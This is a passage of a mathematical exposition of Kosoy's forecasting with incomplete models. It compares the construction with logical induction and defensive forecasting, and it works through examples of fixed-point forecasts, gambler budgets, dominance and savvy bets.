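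The market uses prices that the following adjustment leaves unchanged. Given any price list, the adjustment raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the strategy would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The adjustment is continuous because the strategy is, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which applies to any continuous map from a cube to itself, guarantees that it leaves some price list unchanged. At those prices the strategy buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and neither trade can make money.

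Suppose a strategy buys 0.7 − p shares of one sentence at price p, and sells when that number is negative. The adjustment moves every price to p + (0.7 − p) = 0.7, where the strategy stops trading. A strategy that buys one share at any price drives the price to 1. If a strategy trades φ against "not not φ", and their prices are p and q, each adjustment swaps the two prices, so repeating it doesn't lead to a fixed point unless p = q already. The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to reach it. An exact fixed point may also involve irrational prices. MarketMaker therefore searches through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one that is good enough, and the allowance of 2⁻ⁿ ensures that this search ends.

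Many traders at once create a new difficulty. MarketMaker can take in the sum of their trades and keep the total from winning, but one trader could still win without limit if another lost equally fast. Budgeter removes this possibility. It takes in a budget of b dollars, a trader's strategies up to day n and the earlier prices, and gives out a version of the trader's strategy for day n that cannot overspend. For each plausible world, let R be the money left in that world, meaning b plus the gains or minus the losses so far, and let L be what today's trade would lose there. Budgeter multiplies the whole trade by

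the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of 1 / max(1, L/R).

If a trader has a budget of $5 and has already lost $3 in some world, R is $2. If today's trade would lose $4 in that world, the factor is at most 1/2. The factor depends on today's prices through L, but it varies continuously with them, so the scaled trades are still a legitimate strategy. A trader whose original trades have lost b dollars or more in some plausible world on an earlier day stops trading for good. Budgeter has no effect on a trader that always stays within its budget.

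Budgeter also uses the deductive process to determine which worlds are plausible. MarketMaker does not use it and guards against every world, including those that a proof has already excluded.

TradingFirm takes the prices from earlier days and outputs one strategy for day n that combines all the traders. It uses a list of all pairs of a program and a polynomial. The kth trader on the list runs its program for as many steps as its polynomial allows, and trades nothing if the program doesn't output a valid strategy in time. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list. The kth trader joins on day k, which keeps each day's work finite.

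Nobody can tell in advance how large a budget a trader needs, so TradingFirm includes a copy of each trader for every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Since that copy can lose at most b dollars before weighting, the whole firm can lose at most $2, which is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × b over all k and b.

Each day, TradingFirm computes its strategy from the earlier prices, and MarketMaker sets that day's prices in response to that strategy. No trader on the list can exploit these prices. Suppose that trader k, which never exceeds budget b, has gained G dollars since joining. The firm then has at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇG − 2 dollars, because all the other copies together have lost at most $2. MarketMaker keeps the firm below $1, so G is less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.

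This bound is finite for every trader, which is all the criterion requires, but it can be very large. It is $12 for the first trader when its budget is $1, and about $3.2 billion for the twentieth trader when its budget is $10.

### What Kosoy kept and what changed

In January 2017, Kosoy restated logical induction in terms of measure theory, keeping the market maker, the budgets and the weighted combination of traders. The table compares logical induction with the version in the May 2017 paper.

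| Part of the design | Logical induction | Forecasting with incomplete models |
|---|---|---|
| Possible world | "true" or "false" for every sentence | an infinite sequence of observations |
| Beliefs at step n | a finite list of prices | a probability measure over sequences |
| New information | theorems from a computable process | random observations |
| What bettors buy | shares in sentences | any continuous function of the sequence |
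| Who may bet | all efficiently computable traders | any countable family of gamblers |
| Price setting | daily gain of at most 2⁻ⁿ | no gain at all |
| Loss limit | Budgeter | the same rule, for each history |
| Combination | TradingFirm, weights 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ | a weighted sum with other weights |
| Requirement | no trader exploits the market | the forecaster dominates every gambler |

The algorithm requires only a set of possible worlds and a way to exclude some of them over time, so it doesn't depend on the rest of logic. The restatement therefore starts from any compact Polish space X and a sequence of closed sets X = X₀ ⊇ X₁ ⊇ X₂ …, where Xₙ contains the points that are still possible at step n. If X is the set of truth assignments that respect "and", "or" and "not", Xₙ contains the assignments that make every theorem listed by step n true. If X is the set of infinite bit sequences, Xₙ contains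 the sequences that begin with the first n observed bits.

Replacing price lists with probability measures has a larger effect. The prices of a logical inductor become consistent only in the limit, so on a given day they can violate the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a market that on day 17 prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200%. A measure can't do this, because it satisfies all the laws of probability from the start. Using measures gives up little when forecasting observations, but in a theory of mathematical uncertainty it would give up part of the original aim, since a measure over the truth assignments just described has every consequence of propositional logic built in.

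Kosoy's market maker also uses the observations directly, since every forecast must agree with the history so far. By contrast, a logical inductor's price for a theorem may stay below $1 for some time after the deductive process has produced it, until traders push the price up.

Measures also make expected values simple. A logical inductor has prices only for sentences, so Garrabrant and colleagues have to build the expected value of an uncertain quantity X between 0 and 1 out of many prices. With precision k, their definition is

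Eₖ(X) = (1/k) × [ P("X > 0") + P("X > 1/k") + … + P("X > (k−1)/k") ].

If X is certainly 0.37 and k is 10, the first four sentences have price 1 and the other six have price 0, so the result is 0.4. The approximation improves as k grows. The more obvious formula, which multiplies possible values by their probabilities, could give results below 0 or above 1 while the prices are still inconsistent.

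In Kosoy's version a gambler can buy any continuous function β of the sequence, and its price is the expected value of β under the forecast μ. The gambler's profit on a sequence x is

β(μ, x) − E_μ[β(μ, ·)].

If the forecast is a fair coin, someone who buys the number of heads in the next two flips pays $1, and ends up $1 ahead after two heads and $1 behind after two tails. Sentences are a special case in which β takes only the values 0 and 1.

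Bets must be continuous functions of the sequence of observations, a restriction with no counterpart in logic. Because the space of sequences is compact, a long enough finite beginning almost determines the value of a continuous function, so every bet nearly settles after finitely many observations. No gambler can buy a share in "there will be infinitely many ones", because no finite beginning rules that event in or out. A logical inductor, by contrast, can price sentences that will never be proved or refuted. The restriction fits Kosoy's theorem, which uses a distance between forecasts that depends only on the expected values of continuous functions.

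The January restatement still had a fixed sequence of possible sets, as in logical induction, where one deductive process leads to one sequence of prices. In the May paper the observations are random, so the forecaster needs a forecast for every history that could occur, and each gambler needs a bet for every history and every record of past forecasts. Kosoy requires these rules to be measurable so that statements such as "the forecasts converge with probability 1" make sense. Dominance must hold on every individual sequence of observations and involves no probabilities for them. The true environment matters only when one asks whether a particular gambler makes a profit.

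Finally, Kosoy dropped computability, arguing that numerical approximations obscure questions about information. The market maker can then use an exact fixed point instead of searching through rational prices, so the allowance of 2⁻ⁿ is no longer needed. Bets still have to be continuous in the current forecast, but they can depend on earlier forecasts in any measurable way, since the market maker has already chosen those. Gamblers no longer have to run in polynomial time, and any countable family of them will do. The family must be countable because every gambler needs a positive weight, and uncountably many positive numbers can't have a finite sum.

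### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) had already used the same kind of price for a single yes-or-no event, and Kosoy credits it with a similar idea. In its game, a player called Skeptic announces a continuous function S(p), the number of shares it will buy at price p. Forecaster then chooses p, and the event either happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0). Skeptic gains S(p)(y − p). Forecaster picks a price at which S(p) = 0 if there is one, and otherwise chooses 1 if S is always positive and 0 if it is always negative. Skeptic then can't gain, whatever happens. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) finds the zero by binary search, which locates it to within a thousandth in ten halvings. Continuity matters here for the same reason as in logical induction. The statistician Philip Dawid described an adversary that makes the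 event happen exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, so no forecasts can be right in the strictest sense. Against this adversary, the defensive forecasts approach 0.5, and a Skeptic whose bets must vary continuously with the price cannot profit from them.

Kosoy's forecasts cover entire infinite sequences, while those in the 2005 paper give one probability at a time. But others had already extended the idea beyond single bits. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, a follow-up to the 2005 paper, covers a general class of games that includes events with several outcomes. A 1976 lemma by the computer scientist Leonid Levin covers measures on general spaces. Vovk states it in *Predictions as statements and decisions* for tests that give each outcome a nonnegative score. The score also depends on the forecast, and its expected value under that forecast is at most 1. If the outcomes form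 a compact metric space and the scores satisfy a weak continuity condition, then for each such test there is a forecast under which no outcome scores above 1.

Levin's lemma applies directly to betting. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and can't lose more than that, and its score is the money it holds after the outcome. Every bet is fair according to the forecast, so the expected score is exactly 1. By the lemma, there is a forecast at which the gambler never ends up with more than $1.

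## A forecast that no gambler can beat

At every step, a fixed-point theorem provides a forecast against which the gamblers' combined bet cannot win. But one gambler could still gain endlessly if another's endless losses offset those gains, so the market also needs the budgets and weights of logical induction. Together, these tools give a forecaster that dominates every gambler on a countable list. This half of Kosoy's proof does not refer to incomplete models or the true environment.

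### Bets, payoffs and dominance

Here ν denotes a forecast, and μ still denotes the true environment. A bet β is a continuous function of the forecast ν and the sequence of observations x. Its payoff is its value β(ν, x) minus its price, which is its expected value under ν, so every bet is fair by the forecast's own probabilities. Adding the same amount to β on all sequences doesn't change the payoff, because the price rises by that amount too. Since the bet depends on the forecast, the gambler in effect submits a schedule of how many shares it will buy at every possible price.

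Some bets stay open for a long time, so a gambler's total payoff depends on the whole sequence. Among the sequences that agree with the observations so far, the total has a smallest and a largest value. For example, suppose a gambler buys two shares in "the fifth bit is 1" at a price of 0.4 before seeing any bits. Its total is −0.8 if the fifth bit is 0 and 1.2 if it is 1. If the price is 0.7 two bits later and the gambler sells both shares, its total becomes 0.6 on every sequence, although the fifth bit is still unknown.

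Under the paper's Definition A.2, a forecaster dominates a gambler if, on every sequence x where the smallest possible total always stays above some fixed number, the largest possible total always stays below some fixed number. The definition counts open bets at their worst when it measures losses and at their best when it measures gains, so a dominating forecaster also limits winnings from bets that haven't been settled.

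A forecaster that always gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 1 fails this test on some sequences. A gambler could bet on 1 with two shares, double its stake after every 0 and return to two shares after every 1. Each 1 would then leave it 1 ahead of where it stood after the previous 1. If the sequence never has more than three 0s in a row, the gambler never risks falling more than 15 below its starting point, and its profit grows without limit. If the sequence contains longer and longer runs of 0s, the gambler's possible losses have no limit, so the definition doesn't require the forecaster to limit its profit.

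Dominance depends on how much money a gambler can make, so a forecaster can dominate a gambler and still be wrong every time. Suppose a rule f predicts the next observation from the history, and a gambler always buys one share in that prediction. A forecaster that is always certain of f's prediction dominates this gambler, even if f is always wrong, because it sells each share for 1, the most the share can ever pay. Vovk and colleagues found the same effect with yes-or-no forecasts. A betting strategy that detects forecasts that are too low on average always bets on 1, and the forecaster that defeats it always forecasts 1. When a second strategy that detects forecasts that are too high is added, the forecasts are all 0 or 1, and their sum never differs from the number of 1s observed by more than one. The forecasts become more interesting when the stakes depend on the price.

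### The fixed point

By Lemma A.1, for every bet β there is a forecast ν that puts all its probability on the sequences where β(ν, ·) is largest. No one can win the bet at this forecast, because the payoff on any sequence is the bet's value there minus its expected value under ν. That expected value equals the maximum, so the payoff is never positive.

The best sequences depend on the forecast. For each forecast ν, let K(ν) be the set of all measures that put their whole probability on the sequences where β(ν, ·) is largest. The lemma requires a forecast ν that belongs to its own set K(ν). Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 that such fixed points exist for suitable set-valued maps in Euclidean space. The lemma requires the later extension to infinite-dimensional spaces by Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan, because the probability measures over infinite sequences form an infinite-dimensional space.

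The theorem requires a compact, convex domain, and the set of all measures on a compact space is compact and convex. Each K(ν) must be nonempty and convex. It is nonempty because a continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum at some sequence, and the measure that gives this sequence probability 1 belongs to K(ν). It is convex because a mixture of two measures that put all their probability on sequences maximizing β(ν, ·) does the same. Finally, K must have a closed graph. Suppose forecasts ν₁, ν₂, … approach ν, and measures κ₁, κ₂, …, with each κᵢ in K(νᵢ), approach κ. For every i, the expected value of β(νᵢ, ·) under κᵢ equals the maximum of β(νᵢ, ·). Both sides converge because β is continuous, so the equality also holds in the limit, and κ belongs to K(ν). The theorem then gives a forecast ν that belongs to K(ν).

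For example, suppose a single observation can be 0, 1 or 2, and the forecast gives these values probabilities ν₀, ν₁ and ν₂. A gambler buys 0.9 − ν₀ shares in 0 and 0.5 − ν₁ shares in 1, and sells ν₂ shares in 2. At the forecast (0.7, 0.3, 0), the gambler buys 0.2 shares in each of 0 and 1 and doesn't trade in 2. These shares cost 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.2 and pay 0.2 if the observation is 0 or 1, so the gambler breaks even. If the observation is 2, the gambler loses 0.2. The forecast is a fixed point because all its probability is on the two values where the bet is worth most. It gives 2 probability zero simply because no gambler is betting on it.

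In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) proves an equivalent statement with a different argument, which goes back to Levin. Each outcome has a set of forecasts at which the bet doesn't win if that outcome occurs, and the lemma needs a forecast that belongs to all these sets. Under any forecast, the bet's average payoff is at most zero, so it can't win on every outcome that is possible under that forecast. A theorem by Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz then shows that any finite number of the sets have a forecast in common, and compactness extends this to infinitely many.

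*Defensive Generation* (2026) uses defensive forecasting for outcomes more complex than yes or no. The goal is to produce forecasts whose samples a given family of tests can't distinguish from the real outcomes.

### Why the bets must be continuous

With two outcomes, continuity guarantees a price at which the bet can't win. Suppose a share pays 1 if the next bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Call a price safe against an outcome if the bet doesn't win when that outcome occurs. The price 1 is safe against 1, because a share that costs 1 and pays 1 brings no gain, and the price 0 is likewise safe against 0. Every price is safe against at least one outcome, since no fair bet wins on both. If the bet changes continuously with the price, both sets of safe prices contain their end points. Two such sets can't cover the interval from 0 to 1 without sharing a price, and the bet can't win at that price.

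The argument fails for a gambler that buys one share at any price below 0.5 and sells one share at any price of 0.5 or more, like the discontinuous trader in logical induction. Prices below 0.5 are safe against 0 and the rest are safe against 1, so the two sets cover the whole interval but share no price.

A forecaster that uses random numbers can limit a discontinuous gambler's average gains. Vovk shows that the forecaster can draw its forecast at random from a few values that lie close together, and that two values are enough when there are two outcomes. Against the gambler that switches at 0.5, the forecaster can choose 0.499 or 0.5 with equal probability. If the bit is 1, the gambler gains 0.501 in the first case and loses 0.5 in the second. If the bit is 0, it loses 0.499 in the first case and gains 0.5 in the second. Either way, the gambler's average gain is 0.0005, and the forecaster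 can shrink the gap between the two values from round to round so that the average gains add up to a finite amount.

Drawing the forecast at random only works if the outcome doesn't depend on the draw, and in Vovk's game Reality has to announce the outcome before the draw. An environment that reacts to the drawn forecast can still let the gambler win about half a share every round. Kosoy's theorem covers such environments, so it uses deterministic forecasts and restricts the gamblers to continuous bets.

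### A forecast for every history

Lemma A.1 deals with one bet, but a forecaster needs a forecast after every possible history, and that forecast has to agree with the history. Applying the lemma only to the sequences that begin with a history y gives a forecast that agrees with y. These sequences also form a compact space, so the same proof works.

A bet may have many fixed points, however, and the forecaster has to choose one. For example, if the only gambler buys 0.7 − p shares in outcome 1 at any price p below 0.7 and does nothing at higher prices, every price from 0.7 to 1 is a fixed point. If the observation sets are finite, any choice will do, because there are only finitely many histories of each length. If the observations are real numbers, there is a continuum of histories, and a careless choice could violate the requirement that the forecaster be a measurable function of the history.

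The forecast can't always be chosen to vary continuously with the bet. If a gambler buys t shares in 1 at every price, the only fixed point is 1 when t is positive and 0 when t is negative, so the forecast has to jump as t passes through zero. Measurable functions may jump, and Lemma A.2 proves that a measurable choice exists. Kosoy shows that the set of all combinations of a history, a bet and a suitable forecast is closed, then obtains the choice from a theorem by Kazimierz Kuratowski and Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski. The theorem applies when each input's set of options is closed and nonempty and when, for any open region of forecasts, the inputs that have an option in the region form a measurable set.

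The forecaster for a single gambler is built one step at a time. The gambler's first bet determines the first forecast. After the first observation, the gambler's next bet depends only on that observation and the first forecast, so a fixed point again gives the next forecast, and every later step works the same way. No bet has a positive payoff on any sequence that is still possible, so the gambler's total never rises above zero and the forecaster dominates the gambler.

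### Two gamblers and one price

With several gamblers, the forecaster can apply the same method to the sum of their bets, but this isn't enough by itself. Suppose two gamblers bet in every round, and only on the next bit. The 0.7 gambler buys max(0.7 − p, 0) shares in 1, so it bets only when the price p is below 0.7. The 0.4 gambler buys max(p − 0.4, 0) shares in 0, so it bets only when p is above 0.4.

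A share in 0 costs 1 − p, and buying it has the same effect as selling a share in 1. The combined bet is therefore zero when 0.7 − p = p − 0.4, which gives p = 0.55. At this price, the 0.7 gambler holds 0.15 shares in 1 and the 0.4 gambler holds 0.15 shares in 0. If the bit is 1, the 0.7 gambler gains 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.0675 and the 0.4 gambler loses the same amount. If the bit is 0, the 0.4 gambler gains 0.15 × 0.55 = 0.0825 and the 0.7 gambler loses the same amount.

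Now let each bit be 1 with probability 0.75, independently of the others. The 0.7 gambler gains 0.15 × (0.75 − 0.55) = 0.03 a round on average, and the 0.4 gambler loses 0.03. Without any limit on losses, the price stays at 0.55 and the combined bet never makes a profit, but the 0.7 gambler is about 30 ahead after a thousand rounds. With probability 1, its winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, so the forecaster does not dominate it.

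The price improves once the 0.4 gambler has to bet less. If its stake falls to a tenth of its size, the balance becomes 0.7 − p = 0.1 × (p − 0.4), and the price rises to about 0.673.

| Size of the 0.4 gambler's stake | Price of 1 | Shares the 0.7 gambler buys | Its average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| full | 0.550 | 0.150 | 0.0300 |
| one tenth | 0.673 | 0.027 | 0.0021 |
| one hundredth | 0.697 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |

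The winning gambler can only win money from gamblers on the other side, so its profit shrinks as the losing gambler's stake shrinks. The price moves towards 0.7 but not to the true probability of 0.75, because the 0.7 gambler does not bet when the price is 0.7 or higher. Its bets enforce only the incomplete model "the next bit is 1 with probability at least 0.7". Moving the price closer to 0.75 requires more gamblers with other thresholds.

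### A budget for each gambler

Kosoy's operator Λ_b turns a gambler into one that can't lose more than b. It uses the same scaling rule as logical induction's Budgeter, with the sequences that are still possible in place of the plausible worlds.

The gambler bets exactly as before until a bet could lose more than remains in its budget. Λ_b scales that bet down so that it can lose only the remaining amount, and the gambler never bets again. For example, if the 0.4 gambler has 0.05 left and its next bet could lose 0.0675, Λ_b shrinks that bet to 74% of its size.

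Treating each sequence separately makes the rule less restrictive than a simple cash account. Suppose a gambler with a budget of 1 buys a share in "the fifth bit is 1" for 0.6 and later buys the opposite share for 0.5. Together the shares cost 1.1, which is more than the budget, but one of them will pay 1. The gambler therefore loses 0.1 whatever the fifth bit is, and the rule allows both purchases in full.

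Under this rule, the gambler's total never falls below −b on any sequence that is still possible. The total stays above −b on all of these sequences until a bet would overrun the budget. The rule then scales that bet so that its loss on each sequence is at most the budget remaining on that sequence, and allows no bets afterwards.

As in logical induction, the market includes a copy of each gambler for every budget 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Kosoy gives the copy with budget b the weight ζ(b) = 1/b³. That copy can lose at most b × 1/b³ = 1/b², so the sum can lose at most

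1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

Weights of 1/b² would be too large, because the possible losses would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity. The infinite sum of copies is still a legitimate bet, because no copy ever bets more than the original gambler and the weights add up to about 1.20, so the series converges uniformly and the sum is continuous.

As a gambler loses money, its copies stop betting, starting with the one with the smallest budget. Their combined bets start at full strength and fall to about 17% of that once the copy with budget 1 has stopped, about 6% after the copy with budget 2, and about 3% after the next. The strength never reaches zero, so the gambler keeps some influence on the price however badly it has done.

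### From one gambler to countably many

Number the gamblers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give gambler k the additional weight ξ(k) = 1/(k + 1)². Each gambler's copies can lose at most π²/6 before this weighting, so all the gamblers together can lose at most

(π²/6) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π⁴/36 ≈ 2.71.

This limit holds on every sequence, for all time and for infinitely many gamblers.

As in logical induction, gambler k joins the market only at step k. This allows the list to contain gamblers whose bets grow faster than the weights shrink, for which an infinite sum might not converge. Kosoy's proof has a small gap here. Its formulas apply the budgets first and then leave out gambler k's bets before step k. A gambler's budget could then count large winnings from early bets that the market never included and let the gambler stake them later, so the combined losses might exceed π⁴/36. Setting the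 early bets to zero before applying the budgets, as logical induction does, closes the gap. Leaving out finitely many bets changes a gambler's total only by a bounded amount, so it doesn't affect whether the forecaster dominates that gambler.

Suppose the two gamblers from the example are the only ones on the list, with the 0.7 gambler first. The 0.4 gambler then has a quarter of the 0.7 gambler's weight, and once both have joined, the price is 0.64 instead of 0.55. If the order were reversed, the price would be 0.46. The order of the list thus acts much like a Bayesian prior, since it affects the early forecasts and matters less as losing gamblers use up their budgets. At 0.64, the 0.4 gambler's unweighted bets lose about 0.026 a round on average, so its copy with a budget of 1 lasts about forty rounds. If all the 0.7 gambler's copies are still active, the price then rises to about 0.688.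 It reaches about 0.695 when the copy with a budget of 2 stops.

For any countable family of gamblers, there is a forecaster that dominates all of them (Theorem A.1). The forecaster treats the weighted sum of all the copies as a single gambler and chooses a fixed point of its bet at every step. The combined total is then never positive on any sequence that is still possible.

The rest of the proof follows the argument that limited a trader's gains in logical induction. Suppose gambler k's possible losses never reach some number c. Then all its copies with budgets of c or more make the same bets it does. Their combined weight w is ξ(k) times the sum of 1/b³ over all whole numbers b from c up. All the other copies in the market can together lose at most π⁴/36. Since the market's combined total is never positive, gambler k's total since joining can't exceed π⁴/36 divided by w, so the forecaster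 dominates gambler k.

The argument also works with any positive budget weights ζ(b) for which the sum of b × ζ(b) is finite, and with any positive gambler weights that have a finite sum. The weights must be positive because the argument divides by w.

Perdomo and Recht describe another way to combine many tests, which needs no budgets. In each round, the forecaster multiplies each test's stake by that test's total profit so far, adds the results and chooses a price at which the combined bet can't win. A test that has lost money therefore has its bets reversed in the sum. This takes little computation for yes-or-no events, and after T rounds no test has gained or lost more than a constant times √T. Each test's average profit per round thus tends to zero, but its total profit may still grow without limit. With a constant of 1, a test could be 100 ahead after ten thousand rounds and 1,000 ahead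 after a million. Dominance rules out such unlimited growth for any gambler whose possible losses stay bounded.

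## Turning a true model into profit, and profit into convergence

A dominant forecaster limits every gambler's winnings. This guarantees accurate forecasts only if some gambler would otherwise win without limit against inaccurate ones. The second half of Kosoy's proof therefore constructs, for each incomplete model M, gamblers that profit steadily if M is true and the forecasts stay away from M.

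### A bet that pays under every member of the model

A gambler for M needs a function f of the observations whose expected value is higher under every measure in M than under the forecast. The gambler buys f at its expected value under the forecast. If M is true, the expected profit is positive whichever measure in M is the true environment.

Which function the gambler should buy depends on the forecast. For example, the noisy sensor shows each of three symbols with probability at least 0.1. If the forecast for the symbols 0, 1 and 2 is (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), the gambler can buy a share in "the next symbol is not 2", which costs 0.1 and is worth at least 0.2 on average under every member of the model. If the forecast is (0.05, 0.35, 0.6), the same share costs 0.4 and might be worth only 0.2 on average. The gambler can instead buy a share in 0, which costs 0.05 and is worth at least 0.1 on average.

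The Hahn-Banach theorem, a basic result about convex sets, guarantees that a suitable function exists for every forecast at a positive distance from M. In a plane, the theorem means that a straight line can separate the forecast from the convex set. In the triangle of forecasts for three outcomes, each line consists of the forecasts that give some function f the same expected value. The theorem extends this picture to the infinite-dimensional space of measures over sequences. The first informal sketch of the market, *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction*, used the theorem to find a function for each trader to buy.

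The argument requires the model to be convex. Suppose the model contains only two coins, one that lands heads 10% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time, and the forecast is 50%. A gambler who buys heads at that forecast profits on average under the second coin and loses under the first. No bet on the next flip has a positive expected profit under both coins, because the forecast is their average. Once the model includes the mixtures of the two coins, it contains the 50% forecast, and the gambler has no error to correct.

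The convergence proof requires a profit that grows with the distance r between the forecast and M. Kosoy obtains this by enlarging M to include every point less than r away from it. The enlarged set is still convex, and the forecast lies just outside it. A function of size s that separates the forecast from the enlarged set must have an expected profit of at least s × r under every member of M, where size means the norm used to define the distance. This is the best possible guarantee, by the definition of d.

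In infinite dimensions, the theorem gives a linear rule that assigns a value to each measure, but this rule may not be the expected value of any function. Goldstine's theorem supplies a function whose expected value is as close to the rule's value as needed for all probability measures at once. This approximation reduces the margin, so the construction ends with slightly more than half of the best possible guarantee.

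### Savvy bets

A savvy bet has a tolerance ε > 0. For each forecast ν, at distance r from M, the bet β must satisfy two conditions:

1. The largest absolute value of β(ν, ·) is at most r − ε, and the bet is zero if r is ε or less.
2. Under every member of M, the expected value of β(ν, ·) exceeds its price by at least ½(r − ε)r.

The first condition makes the gambler bet less as the forecast approaches the model, and stop once the forecast is within ε of it. The second requires a profit of at least half the best guarantee for a function of size r − ε. Kosoy's bets satisfy a stronger form of the first condition, with the size of the function in place of its largest absolute value.

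For example, let M be the model "the next bit is 1 with probability at least 0.7", let the forecast be 0.5, and let ε be 0.05. The nearest member of M gives 1 a probability of 0.7, so the distance is ⅔ × 0.2 = 0.133. The bet's size can be at most 0.133 − 0.05 = 0.083. Its expected profit must be at least ½ × 0.083 × 0.133 = 0.0056 under every member of M.

Several purchases meet both requirements. Buying s shares in 1 is equivalent to a function with values −s/2 and s/2, whose size is 1.5s, so s can be at most 0.0556. The expected profit is 0.2s if the true probability is 0.7, and higher for the other members of M, so s must be at least 0.0278. The target in Kosoy's proof is three quarters of the largest size, which here means buying 0.0417 shares. The expected profit is then 0.0083 if the true probability is 0.7, and 0.0167 if it is 0.9.

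| Price of 1 | Distance from the model | Largest size of the bet | Guaranteed expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.267 | 0.217 | 0.0289 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.0056 |
| 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.0006 |
| 0.625 or more | 0.05 or less | 0 | 0 |

This gambler stops betting at a price of 0.625, although the model requires 0.7. With a tolerance of 0.01, it would continue until the price reached 0.685.

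### Making the bet continuous

The fixed-point argument works only if each bet varies continuously with the forecast. The Hahn-Banach theorem supplies a function for each forecast separately, so the functions for two nearly identical forecasts could be very different. Kosoy connects them with a 1983 theorem by the economists Nicholas Yannelis and N. D. Prabhakar. For each forecast more than ε away from the model, consider the set of all functions that satisfy strict versions of the two savvy conditions. The theorem provides a choice that varies continuously with the forecast, provided that

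1. each of these sets contains at least one function,
2. each set is convex, and
3. a function that qualifies at one forecast also qualifies at all forecasts close enough to it.

The separation argument establishes the first requirement. The second holds because an average of two qualifying functions stays within the size limit and has the required profit. The third holds because the inequalities are strict, so a small change in the forecast doesn't break them. In the example, buying 0.0417 shares qualifies at every price between about 0.44 and 0.53. The gambler could therefore make one fixed purchase over that range and another over the next, and change gradually from one to the other where the ranges overlap, because the sets are convex and so mixtures of the two purchases also qualify. The theorem extends this construction to much more general spaces.

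As the distance falls towards ε, the limit r − ε falls to zero, so the bet shrinks smoothly to zero too. The informal note *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers* outlines another construction, in which the bet is the negative gradient of a convex function of the distance.

After a history y, the gambler bets for the conditional set Mₙ(y) instead of M. The bet must also be a measurable function of the history, and Kosoy ensures this with the same selection theorem that made the forecast measurable. Of the three conditions on the conditional sets, the closed graph makes the measurable choice possible and convexity makes the separation possible. The third puts the correct forecast in Mₙ(y), so the gambler's expected profit is positive under the true environment. If Mₙ(y) is empty, as it can be after a failed copy under the copying rule, every bet trivially satisfies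 the savvy conditions, so the gambler can place the zero bet.

### Profit in proportion to the stake

A gambling strategy S is a rule that chooses a bet for each history without using past forecasts. All its bets must stay within a common bound. The amount at stake in a bet is the difference between its largest and smallest value over the sequences that are still possible. A strategy is prudent for an environment μ if there is a fixed number α > 0 such that, at every step and against every forecast,

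expected profit under μ ≥ α × amount at stake.

Savvy bets have this property. By the first condition, the bet's largest absolute value is at most r − ε, and by the second, the expected profit is at least ½(r − ε)r. The gambler bets only if r is greater than ε, so the expected profit is at least ε/2 times the bet's largest absolute value. The amount at stake is at most twice that value, so α = ε/4 works for every μ in M.

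With ε = 0.05, this gives α = 0.0125. The gambler in the example does better. Each share puts 1 at stake and the gambler buys only below 0.625, so the expected profit is at least 0.075 per share.

The 0.7 gambler from the earlier two-gambler market isn't prudent for this model. It buys 0.7 − p shares at every price p below 0.7. If the true probability is 0.7, its expected profit is 1% of the stake at a price of 0.69 and 0.1% at 0.699, so no fixed α works for all prices. The tolerance solves this by stopping the gambler from trading at prices where the expected profit is a tiny fraction of the stake.

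Tiny fractions can be dangerous because bad luck may outweigh them. Consider a gambler who wins or loses 1 in every round and whose expected profit in round n is 1/n. After 10,000 rounds, the expected total is about 10, while luck typically moves the total by about 100 in either direction. With probability 1, the gambler's losses eventually exceed any given limit, and dominance then places no limit on the winnings. (The 0.7 gambler would avoid this fate because its stakes shrink together with its margin, but the lemma used in the proof requires a fixed fraction.)

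### Waiting for bets to settle

Even a prudent strategy can fail if its bets take a long time to settle. Savvy bets can concern distant events, because the metrics ρₙ may give full weight to errors many steps ahead.

For example, suppose each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.7, while the forecaster always gives 1 a probability of 0.5. After the nth observation, a gambler buys one share in "bit 2n is 1". After 1,000 observations, about 500 of these bets have settled, with a total profit of about 100. The other 500 are still open and could lose 250. The gambler's worst possible total is therefore about −150, and after 10,000 observations it is about −1,500. Since the possible losses have no limit, a dominant forecaster could go on giving 0.5 forever, even though the settled bets earn 0.2 each on average. Budgets don't help, because a copy of the gambler with a budget of 15 would have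 to stop after about a hundred observations.

Garrabrant and colleagues deal with the same problem in logical induction. In one of their examples, a trader buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. Every batch makes money, but the trader risks more each time, so its possible losses have no limit. For investments that pay off after an unknown delay, they use a trader that tracks which investments already have a guaranteed profit and scales down each new one so that the total amount in investments without a guaranteed profit stays limited.

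Kosoy's version is simpler. The rule Γ turns a strategy S into a gambler ΓS. At each step, ΓS compares the largest and smallest totals that its past bets could still produce. If they differ by at most 1, it makes the bet that S prescribes. Otherwise it does not bet that round.

In the example, ΓS never has more than two shares open, and it bets fewer than twenty times in the first thousand rounds. Its open bets can lose at most 1 in total. It still makes about two more bets each time the number of observations doubles, so its settled profits grow without limit. A forecaster that always gives 0.5 therefore does not dominate it.

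For any strategy S, the total of ΓS on the actual sequence exceeds its smallest possible total by at most 1 plus twice the largest bet that S can make. The switch between betting and sitting out is abrupt, but the rules allow this because it depends only on past forecasts.

### Why a steady edge beats bad luck

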